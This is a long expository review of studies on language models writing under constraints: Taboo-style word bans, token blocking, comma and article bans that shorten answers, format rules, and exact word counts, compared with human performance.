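Huang's experiment is the most direct comparison of forced and free answers. The models saw the same dilemmas and the two possible courses of action, but stated their decision in their own words. Two LLM judges from different companies then recorded which course the model had chosen in each reply, or "no clear commitment". Both judges identified a choice in 97.5% of the 23,035 replies. They rarely disagreed, and only about whether the model had chosen a course at all.

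The models' free-text choices also closely matched their ratings of the two courses of action, with a median correlation of 0.87. Averaging the yes-or-no answers over opposite wordings gave choices that matched the free text equally well. So the models seemed to have fairly stable leanings on these dilemmas, though the answer to a single yes-or-no question could misrepresent them.

The models' high rate of commitment may not carry over to open questions, because the prompt still asked for a decision between two named courses of action. A user who only describes a problem might get a list of considerations, a question or a third suggestion. The voters in 2008 who answered without a list had more freedom than the models did, and 43% of them raised an issue that the pollsters hadn't thought to include. The models may also answer familiar dilemmas more consistently because their training data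 could have included those dilemmas and many discussions of them.

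## Descriptions and plans with the obvious words forbidden

A word ban rules out a few answers, usually the obvious ones, and leaves the rest open, whereas a forced choice permits only a few. In the party game Taboo, a player might have to get others to say "bee" without using the words "honey", "sting" or "insect". The player can fail by saying a banned word, or by giving a clue so vague that nobody guesses the target. A verifier can catch a banned word, but someone has to try guessing the target to show that a clue is too vague.

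### Plans without the usual solution

In *Structured, flexible, and robust*, Collins, Wong and colleagues (2022) used bans to test whether a language model could solve a problem or only repeat the usual answers. They wrote 28 goals to plan for, from cleaning dishes to getting a sofa onto a roof, and 28 unusual events to explain.

One group of participants first wrote plans and explanations with no restriction, giving ten answers to each prompt. An expert then listed the concrete nouns in those answers (for the plans, only in those of the first four to seven people). A new group got the same prompts with the most common noun banned, and another got them with every listed noun banned. In all, 240 people each answered seven prompts. For example, the restriction "without using a trampoline" was added to the goal "Jump over a six foot tall man". One participant suggested a catapult made from a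 resistance band and a tree trunk.

Collins and colleagues used a version of GPT-3 without instruction tuning, according to their code page. They began each prompt with 12 to 15 other goals or events, each with a human answer, to show the model what to write. They also helped the model by asking 370 people how human its answers sounded and dropping the worst ones. They did not filter people's answers this way.

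Another 393 people then rated the answers from 1 to 7 without knowing which came from GPT-3. People's answers scored higher than GPT-3's in both tasks, with and without bans. The bans lowered both sets of ratings, but GPT-3's fell more at each step. The drop in people's ratings was clear for explanations, but the evidence for a drop was fairly weak for plans (p = 0.03, meaning that chance alone would produce such a result about 3% of the time). Collins and colleagues chart the average ratings and test the differences for significance, but don't state how many points each side lost.

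The raters judged how good each plan was overall, so a low score could mean that a plan broke the ban or that it obeyed the ban but wouldn't work. People's plans had both problems. One person, asked to build a parade float without a trailer, evaded the problem by proposing to find out whether other floats managed without one. Another, asked to fix a flat tire without a spare, suggested phoning someone to bring a tire that fits. Both answers were among the examples given to GPT-3.

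GPT-3's mistakes often concerned basic facts about the world. For example, it wrote that blue dye did not show up on a carpet because the carpet was white. It also fell further behind people on unusual goals than on everyday ones. The bans may therefore have hurt its performance mainly by making the problems unfamiliar. If so, the results are weak evidence of how a chat model handles an instruction to avoid something.

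### Newer models without the usual tool

Gjerde, Cheung and Lagnado (2025), in *Reasoning about Affordances*, gave people and newer models 20 problems in which the usual tool was missing. In one, the respondent has to take a hot cake out of the oven without oven mittens, choosing from a beach towel, a saucepan lid, a chef's hat and a balloon. The towel is the right answer, although the lid and the hat have more to do with kitchens.

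In the first experiment, 100 people averaged about 86%. GPT-4o scored about 12 points lower when told to name only the chosen object, but 85% when it assessed each object first. Nearly all of the gap therefore came from restricting the reply, as did one model's wrong answers to the trick sums.

A second experiment with 296 people produced similar results. People scored 88.2%, GPT-4o 86.0% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 81.0%, with both models assessing the objects one at a time. When the list grew to nine objects and the models did not assess each one, people scored 79.1% and GPT-4o 71.0%. GPT-4o had already been 7 points behind people with four objects when it skipped that step, so the longer list barely widened the gap.

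The models still had some gaps in knowledge. To cut a cucumber into cubes without a knife, 80% of people chose a ruler, while GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 mostly preferred a peeler, on the grounds that a ruler isn't sharp.

More recent models have trouble explaining why an object would work. *CreativityBench* (Qian, Ha and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on tasks that require choosing an object and identifying the part and property that make it useful, such as the hard, sharp tip of a key for opening a sealed box. Models often chose a plausible object, but performance dropped by more than 60% when they had to identify the part or property. Telling them to reason step by step helped little.

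*Multi-agent AI systems outperform human teams in creativity* (2026) reports that teams of models clearly beat human teams on six open-ended, practical problems, according to judges who did not know the source of the ideas. Those problems reward new and useful ideas, but they don't test whether a model can find a substitute for a banned solution. None of these three studies repeats Collins and colleagues' procedure. GPT-4o's scores suggest that the gap has narrowed since GPT-3, but they don't show whether bans still hurt a model's written plans more than a person's.

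### Taboo in 30 words

In *Don't Say It!*, Candussio, Padovani and colleagues (2026) tested word bans more directly. They copied 194 cards from an Italian edition of Taboo, each with a target word and a list of forbidden words. Two open-weight models, Google's 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, wrote the clues. The team ran gpt-oss-20b with reasoning mode on and off.

The prompt asked for a description of at most 30 words, with no other text, that would let someone guess the word. A model that couldn't avoid the forbidden words could therefore only break the ban without saying so. For comparison, the team ran a version that did not mention the forbidden words, to see how often the models would use them without the ban.

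A clue could break the rules of the game in three ways:

- An exact violation repeats a forbidden word.
- A word-root violation uses a relative of one, as "wooden" would be if "wood" were forbidden. The prompt explicitly banned these relatives.
- A target-word violation gives away the answer by including it in the clue. The prompt did not forbid this, because the team wanted to see how often it would happen.

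The table shows how often each occurred. "Asked" means the prompt listed the forbidden words. In the last two rows for each model, a program blocked the words instead.

| Model and method | Kept the rules | Exact violation | Word-root violation only | Target word in clue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, ban not mentioned | 34.0% | 52.1% | 12.3% | 1.5% |
| Gemma, asked | 91.2% | 2.6% | 4.6% | 1.5% |
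| Gemma, blocked in advance | 98.5% | 0% | 0% | 1.5% |
| Gemma, blocked word by word | 96.4% | 0% | 0% | 3.6% |
| gpt-oss without reasoning, ban not mentioned | 24.7% | 55.2% | 14.9% | 12.9% |
| gpt-oss without reasoning, asked | 72.2% | 16.0% | 8.7% | 3.1% |
| gpt-oss without reasoning, blocked in advance | 82.5% | 0% | 0% | 17.5% |
| gpt-oss without reasoning, blocked word by word | 82.0% | 0% | 0.5% | 17.5% |
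| gpt-oss with reasoning, ban not mentioned | 34.0% | 45.9% | 17.5% | 4.1% |
| gpt-oss with reasoning, asked | 97.4% | 1.0% | 0.5% | 2.1% |
| gpt-oss with reasoning, blocked in advance | 92.3% | 0% | 0% | 7.7% |
| gpt-oss with reasoning, blocked word by word | 87.1% | 1.0% | 0.5% | 12.4% |

Some rows don't add up to 100% because one clue can contain several violations and the reasoning model sometimes ran out of space before it wrote a clue.

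Asking the models to follow the rules worked well for Gemma and for gpt-oss with reasoning. Without reasoning, gpt-oss broke the rules on more than a quarter of the cards, mostly by using a forbidden word outright. But Gemma followed them on 91.2% of the cards without a reasoning mode, so a model doesn't always need one.

### Why asking sometimes fails

Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, looked at when a request to avoid a word fails. He gave Qwen2.5 7B 2,500 prompts with one obvious answer, such as "The capital of France is", and told it to answer in exactly one word without using that answer. First, he measured p, the probability of the obvious answer when nothing forbade it. An equation fitted to 40,000 replies then gives the share that broke the ban:

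share breaking the ban = σ(−2.95 + 2.76 × p)

By this estimate, the model breaks the ban 5% of the time when it would almost never have chosen the forbidden answer without the ban, 17% when it would have chosen it half the time, and 45% when it would have been certain to choose it.

Naming a word in order to ban it can also make it more likely. The instruction raised the banned word's probability in 27% of the prompts where the ban failed, compared with 13% where it worked. More often, when the ban failed, the instruction lowered the probability, but not by enough. Among prompts where the banned word had a probability of at least 0.8 without the instruction, the instruction lowered it by 0.90 on average when the ban worked and by only 0.19 when it failed.

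Rana's prompts are harsher than Taboo because many of them have no correct answer except the banned word. A model asked to name the capital of France in one word, without "Paris", must either break the ban or say something false. Most models given the trick sums obeyed the rule and answered falsely, whereas a model that breaks Rana's ban often gives the true answer. A Taboo player with 30 words can keep the ban and still describe the target correctly, so Rana's 45% probably overstates the risk in ordinary writing.

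### Blocking the words instead

A program can enforce a ban whether or not the model follows instructions. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and chooses each one according to its probability. If the program sets a token's probability to zero, the model can't produce it. Candussio and colleagues tried two versions of this method.

Advance blocking bans tokens before the model starts writing. To catch related words, it bans every token that could begin a forbidden word or that starts with the same letters as its root. This can block far too many tokens. The card for "accipicchia", an exclamation of surprise, forbids the phrase "per la miseria", which contains the Italian words for "for" and "the", so the program blocked 2,171 tokens, including common prepositions and articles. The average was 469 per card, out of a vocabulary of about 262,000.

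Word-by-word blocking lets the model write freely and checks each word once it is finished. If the word is forbidden or related to a forbidden one, the program goes back to the start of that word, blocks the word's first token at that position only, and lets the model continue. On the "accipicchia" card, the model can still use "per" and "la".

The two versions performed about equally well with a handful of words, but very differently with long lists. In *Antislop*, Paech, Roush and colleagues (2025) used similar methods to remove clichés from models' stories, such as the character name "Elara". When they banned tokens outright for 8,000 patterns, writing quality fell to 28 out of 100, with spelling errors and incoherent text. Going back and rewriting removed all the patterns without lowering quality, but slowed the model's output by 69 to 96%, depending on the length of the list.

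In the Taboo study, blocking removed almost all uses of the forbidden words, but gpt-oss gave away the target more often. Without reasoning, it did so in 3.1% of clues when asked to avoid the forbidden words and 17.5% when blocked from using them. The prompts may explain this. Candussio and colleagues describe only two prompts, and the one that lists the forbidden words belongs to the "asked" condition, so the blocked models probably never saw the list. Without the list, the task looks more like writing a dictionary entry, where repeating the word does no harm, than playing Taboo.

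### Which clues were easier to guess

To measure whether the clues worked, the team gave each one to both models and asked for the target word. They counted a success if the target's first token was among the ten most probable next tokens. These are the success rates with Gemma as the guesser:

| Clue-giver | Ban not mentioned | Asked | Blocked in advance | Blocked word by word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
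| Gemma | 24.7% | 11.3% | 17.5% | 17.0% |
| gpt-oss without reasoning | 17.5% | 18.6% | 24.2% | 24.7% |
| gpt-oss with reasoning | 21.6% | 16.5% | 19.6% | 20.6% |

Asking Gemma to avoid the words more than halved the success rate of its clues, while blocking the words reduced it less. Both versions of gpt-oss also wrote more successful clues when the words were blocked than when they were asked to avoid them. With gpt-oss as the guesser, every success rate was below 10%, but blocking still worked better than asking, except for the clues that gpt-oss wrote without reasoning.

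The team's eight volunteers also did better with the blocked clues, guessing the target from 38.1% of them and from 23.4% of the asked ones. These percentages are consistent with 24 successes out of 63 and 15 out of 64. If the two methods were equally good, a gap at least this large would occur about 7% of the time, so the human result is suggestive at best.

Candussio and colleagues think that blocking words forces a model to find a less obvious but more precise paraphrase, while a model told to avoid them over-complies and gives clues that are too cautious and contain too little information. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it, for instance by also giving the blocked models the list of forbidden words.

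Blocking's advantage may come from clues that leaked the target, since a clue that contains the answer is easy to guess. If people saw equal numbers of clues from each model and always guessed a leaked target, leaks would account for about a third of the advantage with human guessers. When gpt-oss wrote the clues and Gemma guessed, leaks could explain all of the advantage, because they increased by more than successful guesses did.

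Gemma's own clues allow a cleaner comparison because it leaked the target in 1.5% of them both when asked to avoid the forbidden words and when blocked in advance from using them. The Gemma guesser succeeded with 34 of the blocked clues and 22 of the asked ones, and gpt-oss succeeded with 15 and 7. Blocking therefore seems to have made Gemma's clues more informative, apart from any leaks.

Some blocked clues were wrong or misleading. For "semolino" (semolina), Gemma described a small, salty drop of liquid, like a tear. For "falegname" (carpenter), gpt-oss described the art of working with wood, which would lead most people to guess "carpentry". A third method weakened the features inside Gemma that represent the forbidden words. Its clues followed the rules on only 55.7% of cards and switched out of Italian 45% of the time.

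### People playing the same game

The eight volunteers also wrote clues, using different cards from the ones they had guessed. Each gave five spontaneous clues, as in a spoken game, and five deliberate ones, which they had time to think about and write down. All eight then described the same ten cards.

Other volunteers guessed the target from 95% of the spontaneous clues and 85% of the deliberate ones. That is a difference of about four clues out of 40, and players could refine spontaneous clues while someone was guessing, so the result doesn't show that thinking makes clues worse. The deliberate clues are the fairer comparison with the models, which wrote one fixed text. The same volunteers guessed the target from just 31% of the models' clues, far below the 85% for people's deliberate clues. Part of that gap could come from the different cards, or from the 30-word limit, which Candussio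 and colleagues mention only for the models.

The team also scored people's own rule-breaking:

| Human clues | Number | No exact violation | No exact or word-root violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spontaneous | 39 | 97.4% | 82.1% |
| Deliberate | 40 | 100% | 97.5% |
| Shared cards | 80 | 100% | 91.2% |

People almost never said a forbidden word, but when speaking spontaneously they often used a word related to one. Their deliberate clues followed the rules about as often as those of gpt-oss with reasoning when asked (97.4%). Their spontaneous clues followed the rules less often than Gemma's (91.2%) but more often than those of gpt-oss without reasoning (72.2%). The human scores don't include target-word violations, though the models rarely committed these when asked.

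Time to think helped both people and gpt-oss follow the rules, but it didn't make their clues easier to guess. For gpt-oss, the Gemma guesser's success rate fell slightly, from 18.6% without reasoning to 16.5% with it. The difference between people and these small models was in how well others understood their clues.

Larger models may be closer to people in this respect. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote clues for the ten shared cards. Gemma succeeded with 25% of Claude's clues, 30% of Gemini's and 30% of the human clues, but ten cards are too few to rank the clue writers. The people in the study did not guess from the larger models' clues, and Candussio and colleagues do not report how often those clues broke the rules.

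Gemma's low success rate with human clues also makes it a doubtful judge. People guessed most of their colleagues' deliberate clues, while Gemma had the target among its top ten for only 25% of them, and gpt-oss for 2.5%. The team concludes that models are weak guessers, but the test looked only at the first token after the clue and gave the guesser no chance to reason. A model that would have begun with an article or "The word is" could miss even if it was about to give the right answer. The target also hardly ever ranked first, even for sets of clues in which one in six contained it, which suggests a problem with the measure as well as with the guessers.

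### A second clue

The models in the Italian study had one attempt at each card, whereas a Taboo player can hear a wrong guess and try again. *A Third Paradigm for LLM Evaluation* (Schlangen, Hakimov and colleagues, 2025) describes a version in which two copies of a model play live. In one game, Llama 3.1 405B had to describe "ugly" without using "displeasing", "despicable" or "unattractive". It began with "Something that is not pleasing to the eye", and its partner guessed "eyesore". The program then prompted it for another clue. A strict referee might have stopped the game earlier, since "pleasing" is closely related to "displeasing".

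Human players scored 80.5 out of 100 at Taboo over 10 to 15 games, according to *clembench-2024* (Beyer, Chalamalasetti and colleagues, 2024). The players were the researchers themselves, who knew the games well and describe the result as expert performance. Schlangen and colleagues report averages of 86.9 for people and 82.2 for o3-mini, but these cover several games, so they don't show which is better at Taboo.

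Practice at such games does not necessarily make a model better at following rules elsewhere. In *Playpen*, Horst, Mazzaccara and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B to imitate successful games, including Taboo. Its score on the games it had practiced rose from 19 to 40 out of 100, but its IFEval score fell from 76.9 to 67.3. When the model instead played the games and learned from the results, its IFEval score barely changed, and its score on unfamiliar games rose from 25 to 34.

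## Banned punctuation and exact word counts

In the Taboo study by Candussio and colleagues, a model could keep a ban and still give its listener too little to guess from, which may be because the forbidden words in that game are the most useful ones. *One Token Away from Collapse* (Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues, 2026) shows that explanations also get much worse under a ban on commas, which carry no facts. The paper calls this effect constraint-induced response collapse, a form of over-compliance in which a model keeps a trivial rule but gives a much shorter and thinner answer than it would have given without the rule.

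### Eight bans on forty questions

The team wrote 40 questions that call for several paragraphs, such as how DNA replicates or how to prepare for a technical job interview. They added a rule to each question, for example "Do not use any commas in your response." Three rules each banned a punctuation mark, one banned lists, one banned the word "the", and one banned five linking words, including "however" and "therefore". The last two rules combined the comma ban with another ban.

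GPT-4o then acted as an LLM judge. It read the free answer and the restricted answer side by side, in random order, and rated how comprehensive each one was from 1 to 10. The result is a relative change:

change = (restricted score − free score) ÷ free score

| Model | Change in comprehensiveness | Pairs in which the free answer won |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | −17.4% | 78.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −25.9% | 97.5% |
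| GPT-4o mini | −31.0% | 99.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −34.7% | 99.4% |
| OLMo 3 7B | −37.7% | 95.9% |
| Qwen3 30B | −37.9% | 99.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −48.1% | 99.7% |

All seven chat models lost, and the 70-billion-parameter Llama lost more than the 8-billion one. The models mostly followed the rules, with Llama 3.1 8B doing so in 94% of its answers and Qwen2.5 in 96%. The main exception was the ban on colons, which Llama followed in 66% of its answers because it kept writing headings such as "Step 1:".

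Llama's average score fell by 26%, from 8.89 to 6.59. In the judge's scoring guide, that is a step down from a thorough answer to one with good coverage and reasonable depth. Because the score is a rating and not a quantity of information, the fall doesn't mean that a quarter of the content disappeared. When Qwen2.5 couldn't use commas, its score fell from 8.97 to 2.60, which the guide describes as very brief or shallow.

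The size of the loss depended on the ban. These are the changes for the four models with a full breakdown:

| Ban | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | GPT-4o mini | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commas | −24% | −31% | −42% | −71% |
| Colons | −17% | −28% | −30% | −44% |
| Semicolons | −13% | −26% | −33% | −42% |
| Lists | −3% | −17% | −15% | −18% |
| "The" | −20% | −24% | −32% | −51% |
| Five linking words | −16% | −23% | −27% | −37% |
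| Commas and colons | −35% | −32% | −41% | −71% |
| Commas and lists | −11% | −27% | −27% | −51% |

Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues think that chat models learn a few patterns for good answers, and that banning any very common word or punctuation mark stops the models from using those patterns. The results for commas and "the" fit this idea, but the result for semicolons fits it badly, because a writer can easily explain something without them. Banning semicolons still lowered GPT-4o mini's score by a third. Perhaps any instruction beginning "Do not use" makes these models answer more plainly. Banning a word the answer would never have contained, such as "giraffe", would test this, but the team did not try it.

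### From 685 tokens to 297

The paper's main example compares Llama 3.1 8B's answers with and without a ban on commas. The unconstrained answer has 685 tokens and the comma-free answer has 297, making it 57% shorter. The opening figure presents these numbers as the lengths of one pair of answers, but the appendix gives them as averages.

Banning commas changes Llama's answers from the first words. Asked to explain gradient descent, a method for training models, Llama normally opens with a bold title, "Gradient Descent: A Simple Explanation". With commas banned, it opens with a plain sentence that begins "Gradient descent is a way to find". Although the ban didn't cover formatting, the score of Llama's answers for use of headings, bold text, lists and code blocks fell from 2.3 to 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 4. The answers also used 41% fewer different content words.

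Without constraints, Qwen2.5 explained vaccines in 402 words, using seven numbered steps. With "the" banned, it wrote a single paragraph of 55 words, in which vaccines introduce weakened microorganisms "into body, prompting immune system to recognize these invaders". It could have used "a" or "your" in most places where an article is missing, so most of the awkward grammar was avoidable.

### Whether the shorter answers tell the reader less

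A short answer can be a good one, especially when the question asks for "simple terms", so the team counted how many facts the restricted answers kept. For eight of the questions, GPT-4o listed 11 to 20 separate claims in each free answer and checked which of them the restricted answer also conveyed, in any wording. On average, the restricted answers kept 49.8% of the claims and were 49.0% as long as the free answers. The team concludes that the models lost facts at about the same rate as words.

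Of the six single bans, the ban on commas shortened answers the most and the ban on lists the least, a difference the averages don't show. The next table compares the two.

| Model | Claims kept without commas | Length kept without commas | Claims kept without lists | Length kept without lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55% | 52% | 59% | 93% |
| Mistral 7B | 50% | 39% | 59% | 106% |
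| Qwen2.5 7B | 34% | 11% | 56% | 69% |

Without lists, Mistral wrote slightly more than before, and GPT-4o rated the results almost as highly, but only 59% of the original claims remained. A model probably includes somewhat different facts each time it answers, so some claims would disappear even without a ban. The team should have compared this figure with the share that remains in a second unrestricted answer to the same question, but did not. If about 60% is normal, Llama lost few of its original facts because of the comma ban, and only Qwen2.5 lost a large share. The count also excludes new facts, which a longer answer has more room to include.

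The human ratings are better evidence that the restricted answers were worse for readers. Ten people with graduate-level training in science or engineering compared 960 pairs of answers from three models. They saw the question and both answers, but weren't told the rule or which answer was restricted. They rated the restricted answers lower on comprehensiveness, by 17% for Mistral, 27% for Llama and 47% for Qwen2.5, which is close to GPT-4o's figures. Helpfulness ratings fell by nearly as much.

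To check that the raters weren't simply rewarding length, the team compared ratings of information with ratings of conciseness and readability, and reports that information fell 1.5 to 2.3 times as much. Its information average leaves out correctness, one of the four information ratings, which fell less than the others. Including it gives a range of about 1.3 to 2.0, so the conclusion holds but by a smaller margin.

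Even correctness fell by 6% to 22%, which is odd because a short answer has fewer statements to get wrong. Avoiding a common word may have led the models into errors, or raters may have judged the short answer more harshly in every respect because they saw it next to a fuller one. The raters also couldn't give credit for following the constraint, though someone who needed a text without commas might prefer a less detailed answer that met that requirement.

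### Rating one answer or comparing two

The same loss almost disappeared when the judge rated one answer at a time. Llama's average drop was 3.5% when GPT-4o mini rated answers singly and 23.4% when it compared them in pairs. For the ban on lists, the drops were 0% and 12.9%.

Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues explain that each sentence in a collapsed answer is clear and mostly accurate, so a judge who has never seen the fuller version can't tell what is missing. Without another answer for comparison, the judge gave unrestricted answers an average of 8.54 out of 10 and restricted ones an average between 7.94 and 8.54, depending on the ban.

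But the two methods also differed in their instructions. The single rating was an average of four qualities, including clarity, and its prompt included an instruction to ignore formatting. The paired prompt included instructions to be discriminating and use the full scale, and it listed "structured explanation" as part of comprehensiveness. These instructions probably account for some of the gap between 3.5% and 23.4%. The human study can't show how much, because its raters saw only pairs.

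The two numbers measure different things. The single judge saw one answer, as a user normally does, and a user may be quite satisfied with that answer. The paired comparison measures it against the answer the user could have had. A company that adds a style rule to its chatbot and then checks the replies one by one could therefore miss most of the loss in quality.

### The planning explanation

The model can write 685 tokens but stops at 297 under the ban. It may be unable to write more, or it may settle on a short answer before it starts. The team argues for the second explanation and calls the collapse in length a failure of planning.

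Its first evidence is a rewriting test with ten questions and two bans. Each model answered freely, then rewrote its own answer under a ban. The table shows how much of the free answer's length remained.

| Model | No commas, one attempt | No commas, rewritten | No "the", one attempt | No "the", rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51% | 100% | 46% | 92% |
| Mistral 7B | 46% | 86% | 57% | 95% |
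| Qwen2.5 7B | 9% | 40% | 16% | 79% |

Across both bans, rewriting kept 96% of the length for Llama, 91% for Mistral and 59% for Qwen2.5. Qwen2.5's vaccine answer grew from 55 words to 323 and regained its seven steps. So at least Llama and Mistral could write long answers under the bans.

However, the rewriting prompt also told the model to keep the answer comprehensive, which the original prompt did not. A request for "a full, detailed answer without commas" might have worked in one attempt. The recovery figures are also based only on word counts, and the team does not report how many of the rewrites kept the ban.

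Another result in the paper supports the planning idea, though the team doesn't use it this way. Banning both lists and commas did less damage than banning commas alone in all four models in the breakdown. Qwen2.5, for example, kept 28% of its length with both rules and 11% with only the comma ban. If the difficulty of the rules caused the collapse, a second rule should have made it worse. But the rule about lists ends with "Write only in flowing prose paragraphs", which describes what to produce and implies more than one paragraph.

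In a separate test, the team told two models not to open with phrases such as "Certainly!" or "Great question!" but did not restrict the rest of the answer. Qwen2.5's answers shrank from 448 words to 113 and became 40% less comprehensive, while Llama's became 18% less comprehensive. The team suggests that a cheerful opening leads a model to write a long, structured answer. Asking for a professional tone also reduced comprehensiveness, by 20% for Qwen2.5 and 13% for Llama. Many companies give their chatbots a similar instruction.

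#### Predicting length before the first word

The second argument uses the numbers inside the model after it has read the prompt and before it has written anything. The team fitted a simple linear formula, called a probe, that predicts the length of the answer from those numbers. They tested it on prompts that they had held back from the fitting and measured its success with R²:

R² = 1 − (squared errors of the probe ÷ squared errors of always guessing the average length)

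A perfect probe scores 1, and one that does worse than guessing the average scores below 0. The best probes scored between 0.51 and 0.94 for five chat models, with higher scores for models that had collapsed more. The scores for two base models were −4.04 and −0.59.

The team takes this as a sign that the model has already planned how much to write. A simpler explanation is that the probe only detects whether the prompt contains a ban. Two thirds of the prompts had one, and they led to much shorter answers, so detecting the ban would be enough to predict length quite well. Suppose answers average 400 words without a ban and 50 with one, with a standard deviation of about 60 words in each group. Knowing whether there was a ban then gives an R² of 0.88. If answers with a ban average 300 words instead, it gives 0.38. R² would therefore be higher the more a ban shortened the answers, even if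 the model had planned nothing.

To show planning, a probe would have to predict which of two answers under the same ban will be longer. The scores for base models don't help much either, because the length of their answers hardly depended on the ban, so there was less to predict. The team also had only 30 samples for them, compared with 120 for each of the three main chat models.

A third check used perplexity to test whether long text without commas or "the" is too unusual for a model to produce. Perplexity is higher when a model assigns a text lower probability, and a perplexity of 2 is like choosing between two equally likely tokens at every step. For Llama's base model, the free answers scored 1.8 and the long rewrites 2.0, so the rewrites were hardly unusual. For Qwen's base model, perplexity rose from 2.0 to 5.1. This fits Qwen's partial recovery and suggests that it had some difficulty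 with the ban itself as well as a planning problem.

#### What the base models add

If collapse comes from instruction tuning, base models should not show it. Under the same bans, the comprehensiveness of Qwen2.5's base model rose by 7%, while Llama's fell by 8% and Mistral's by 11%. The unconstrained answer won 45%, 55% and 59% of the pairs, respectively, fairly close to the 50% expected by chance. Some rules had larger effects. The base Llama's comprehensiveness fell by 23% under a ban on "the", about as much as its chat version's, but rose by 17% under a ban on both commas and lists.

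The contrast is large, especially for Qwen, but the base models' scores had less room to fall. Their free answers scored around 6 out of 10, while the chat models' scored 8 to 9. The base models may also have ignored the rule more often, which could partly explain why they succeeded at rejecting wrong quiz options too. The paper gives compliance rates for two chat models but no base models, so a base model that used commas freely would look robust. Training is still the most likely explanation for Qwen, whose chat version lost nearly half its score, though the experiment doesn't identify which part of the training is responsible.

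### Newer models

The seven models in this study date from 2024 and 2025, and most are small. No comparable test of answer quality exists for GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4, so the evidence on newer models is indirect.

Language models keep bans more reliably than exact word counts. Freeburg (2026), in *The Last Fingerprint*, asked models for 1,000-word essays and counted the em dashes, which many readers associate with AI writing. A direct ban cut GPT-4.1's rate from 11.5 to 3.9 per 1,000 words and DeepSeek V3's from 8.7 to 1.6. The rates for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 fell to zero. Models also differed on banned keywords in *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (2026), where two Llama models avoided them about 81% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet more than 99%. Neither study measured whether the texts got worse.

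Some recent models openly refuse when a ban is severe. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) reports that in tests of letter bans, about nine in ten of GPT-5.4 Pro's failures were refusals whose explanations contained the forbidden letter.

The best hint about how constraints affect quality comes from research on format rules. In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) asked ten models questions in mathematics, science and logic and requested answers in one of four formats, such as JSON, that programs can read easily. The request alone lowered the average accuracy of each of the six open-weight models by 1 to 7 percentage points. GPT-5 nano's accuracy fell by 5 points, but that of Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano rose by 1 to 3. Recent training may therefore have removed much of the loss in accuracy from format rules.

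That doesn't show how banning commas affects answers, because a math answer is scored as right or wrong, and a model can shorten its explanation drastically without losing a point. *Capacity, Not Format* (2026) also cites a causal analysis that found no effect of output format in 43 of 48 scenarios, so some of the earlier losses may have had other causes.

Lee and colleagues found that separating writing from formatting helps. When Qwen3 32B wrote directly in LaTeX, a markup language for documents, a judge's rating of its writing fell by 6.8 points, compared with 0.5 when it wrote freely first and converted the text afterwards. This resembles the recovery from rewriting under a comma ban. Reasoning mode should offer the same chance to plan, and it recovered much of the lost accuracy on questions with right answers. It helped less on the writing tasks, where three of the five models listed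 lost more points under the LaTeX rule with reasoning on than with it off.

### People writing under similar rules

No people wrote answers under the eight bans, so nobody knows whether a person asked to explain vaccines without commas would also write less. Research on other rules gives only rough, mixed evidence.

People can write at length under much stricter bans. World Wide Words, a website about English, describes Ernest Vincent Wright's *Gadsby* (1939), a 50,000-word novel without the letter e, and Georges Perec's *La Disparition* (1969), 300 pages of French without one. Wright and Perec chose their rule and had plenty of time, unlike a survey participant who has ten minutes and doesn't enjoy puzzles.

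A closer parallel is a challenge for scientists to describe their work using only the thousand most common English words. "Thousand" is not on the list, so a million years becomes "10 hundred times 10 hundred years". A participant quoted in Scientific American's *Science in Ten Hundred Words* said that such explanations take more thought and sometimes more words. Llama did the opposite, but the participant's remark is one volunteer's impression.

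People also wrote more under the tighter rule in an experiment on required words. Haught (2015), in *The Role of Constraints in Creative Sentence Production*, asked 22 students for creative sentences containing at least three nouns. The sentences averaged 14.6 words when the students were given all three nouns, as words or pictures, and 12.4 when they were given two and chose the third. The stricter task also took about four and a half seconds longer. This result is hard to compare with the comma-ban result, because required nouns add material to a sentence, while a comma ban only removes something.

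People compress what they say when its length is limited. In *Less is more in language production*, a study of language loss, healthy speakers had to describe things in sentences of only one or two words. Content words such as nouns and verbs made up 91% of what they said, compared with 45% in normal speech. Qwen2.5 did something similar when it couldn't use commas, keeping 34% of its claims in 11% of its original length, although it had no length limit.

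### One word count in six wordings

A verifier can check a word count without judging the quality of the answer. In *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*, Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether models keep the same count when only the phrasing changes. Their test set, WISE, has 100 short requests, such as naming the largest planet, each with a required length of 5, 8, 10 or 12 words. Each model answered every version three times. The table gives the share of answers with exactly the required number of words, for 11 models together and for three of them. N stands for the required number.

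| Wording | All 11 models | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Answer using exactly N words." | 49.5% | 82.3% | 62.7% | 54.7% |
| "Do not use more or fewer than N words." | 39.0% | 78.3% | 67.0% | 38.3% |
| "Never use more or fewer than N words." | 40.8% | 79.3% | 64.7% | 38.7% |
| "Avoid using any number of words other than N." | 28.9% | 79.0% | 43.0% | 4.7% |
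| "Avoid giving an answer that is not exactly N words." | 46.9% | 81.3% | 52.7% | 54.0% |
| "Do not fail to answer using exactly N words." | 50.1% | 80.3% | 56.7% | 52.7% |

Even the plainest wording worked only half the time, though many of the misses were small. Answers to that wording, including the correct ones, were off by an average of 0.7 words, compared with nearly three for the fourth wording. When asked for exactly five words, Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly answered "Jupiter is the largest planet", but under the fourth wording it added an unnecessary "here" and missed the word count.

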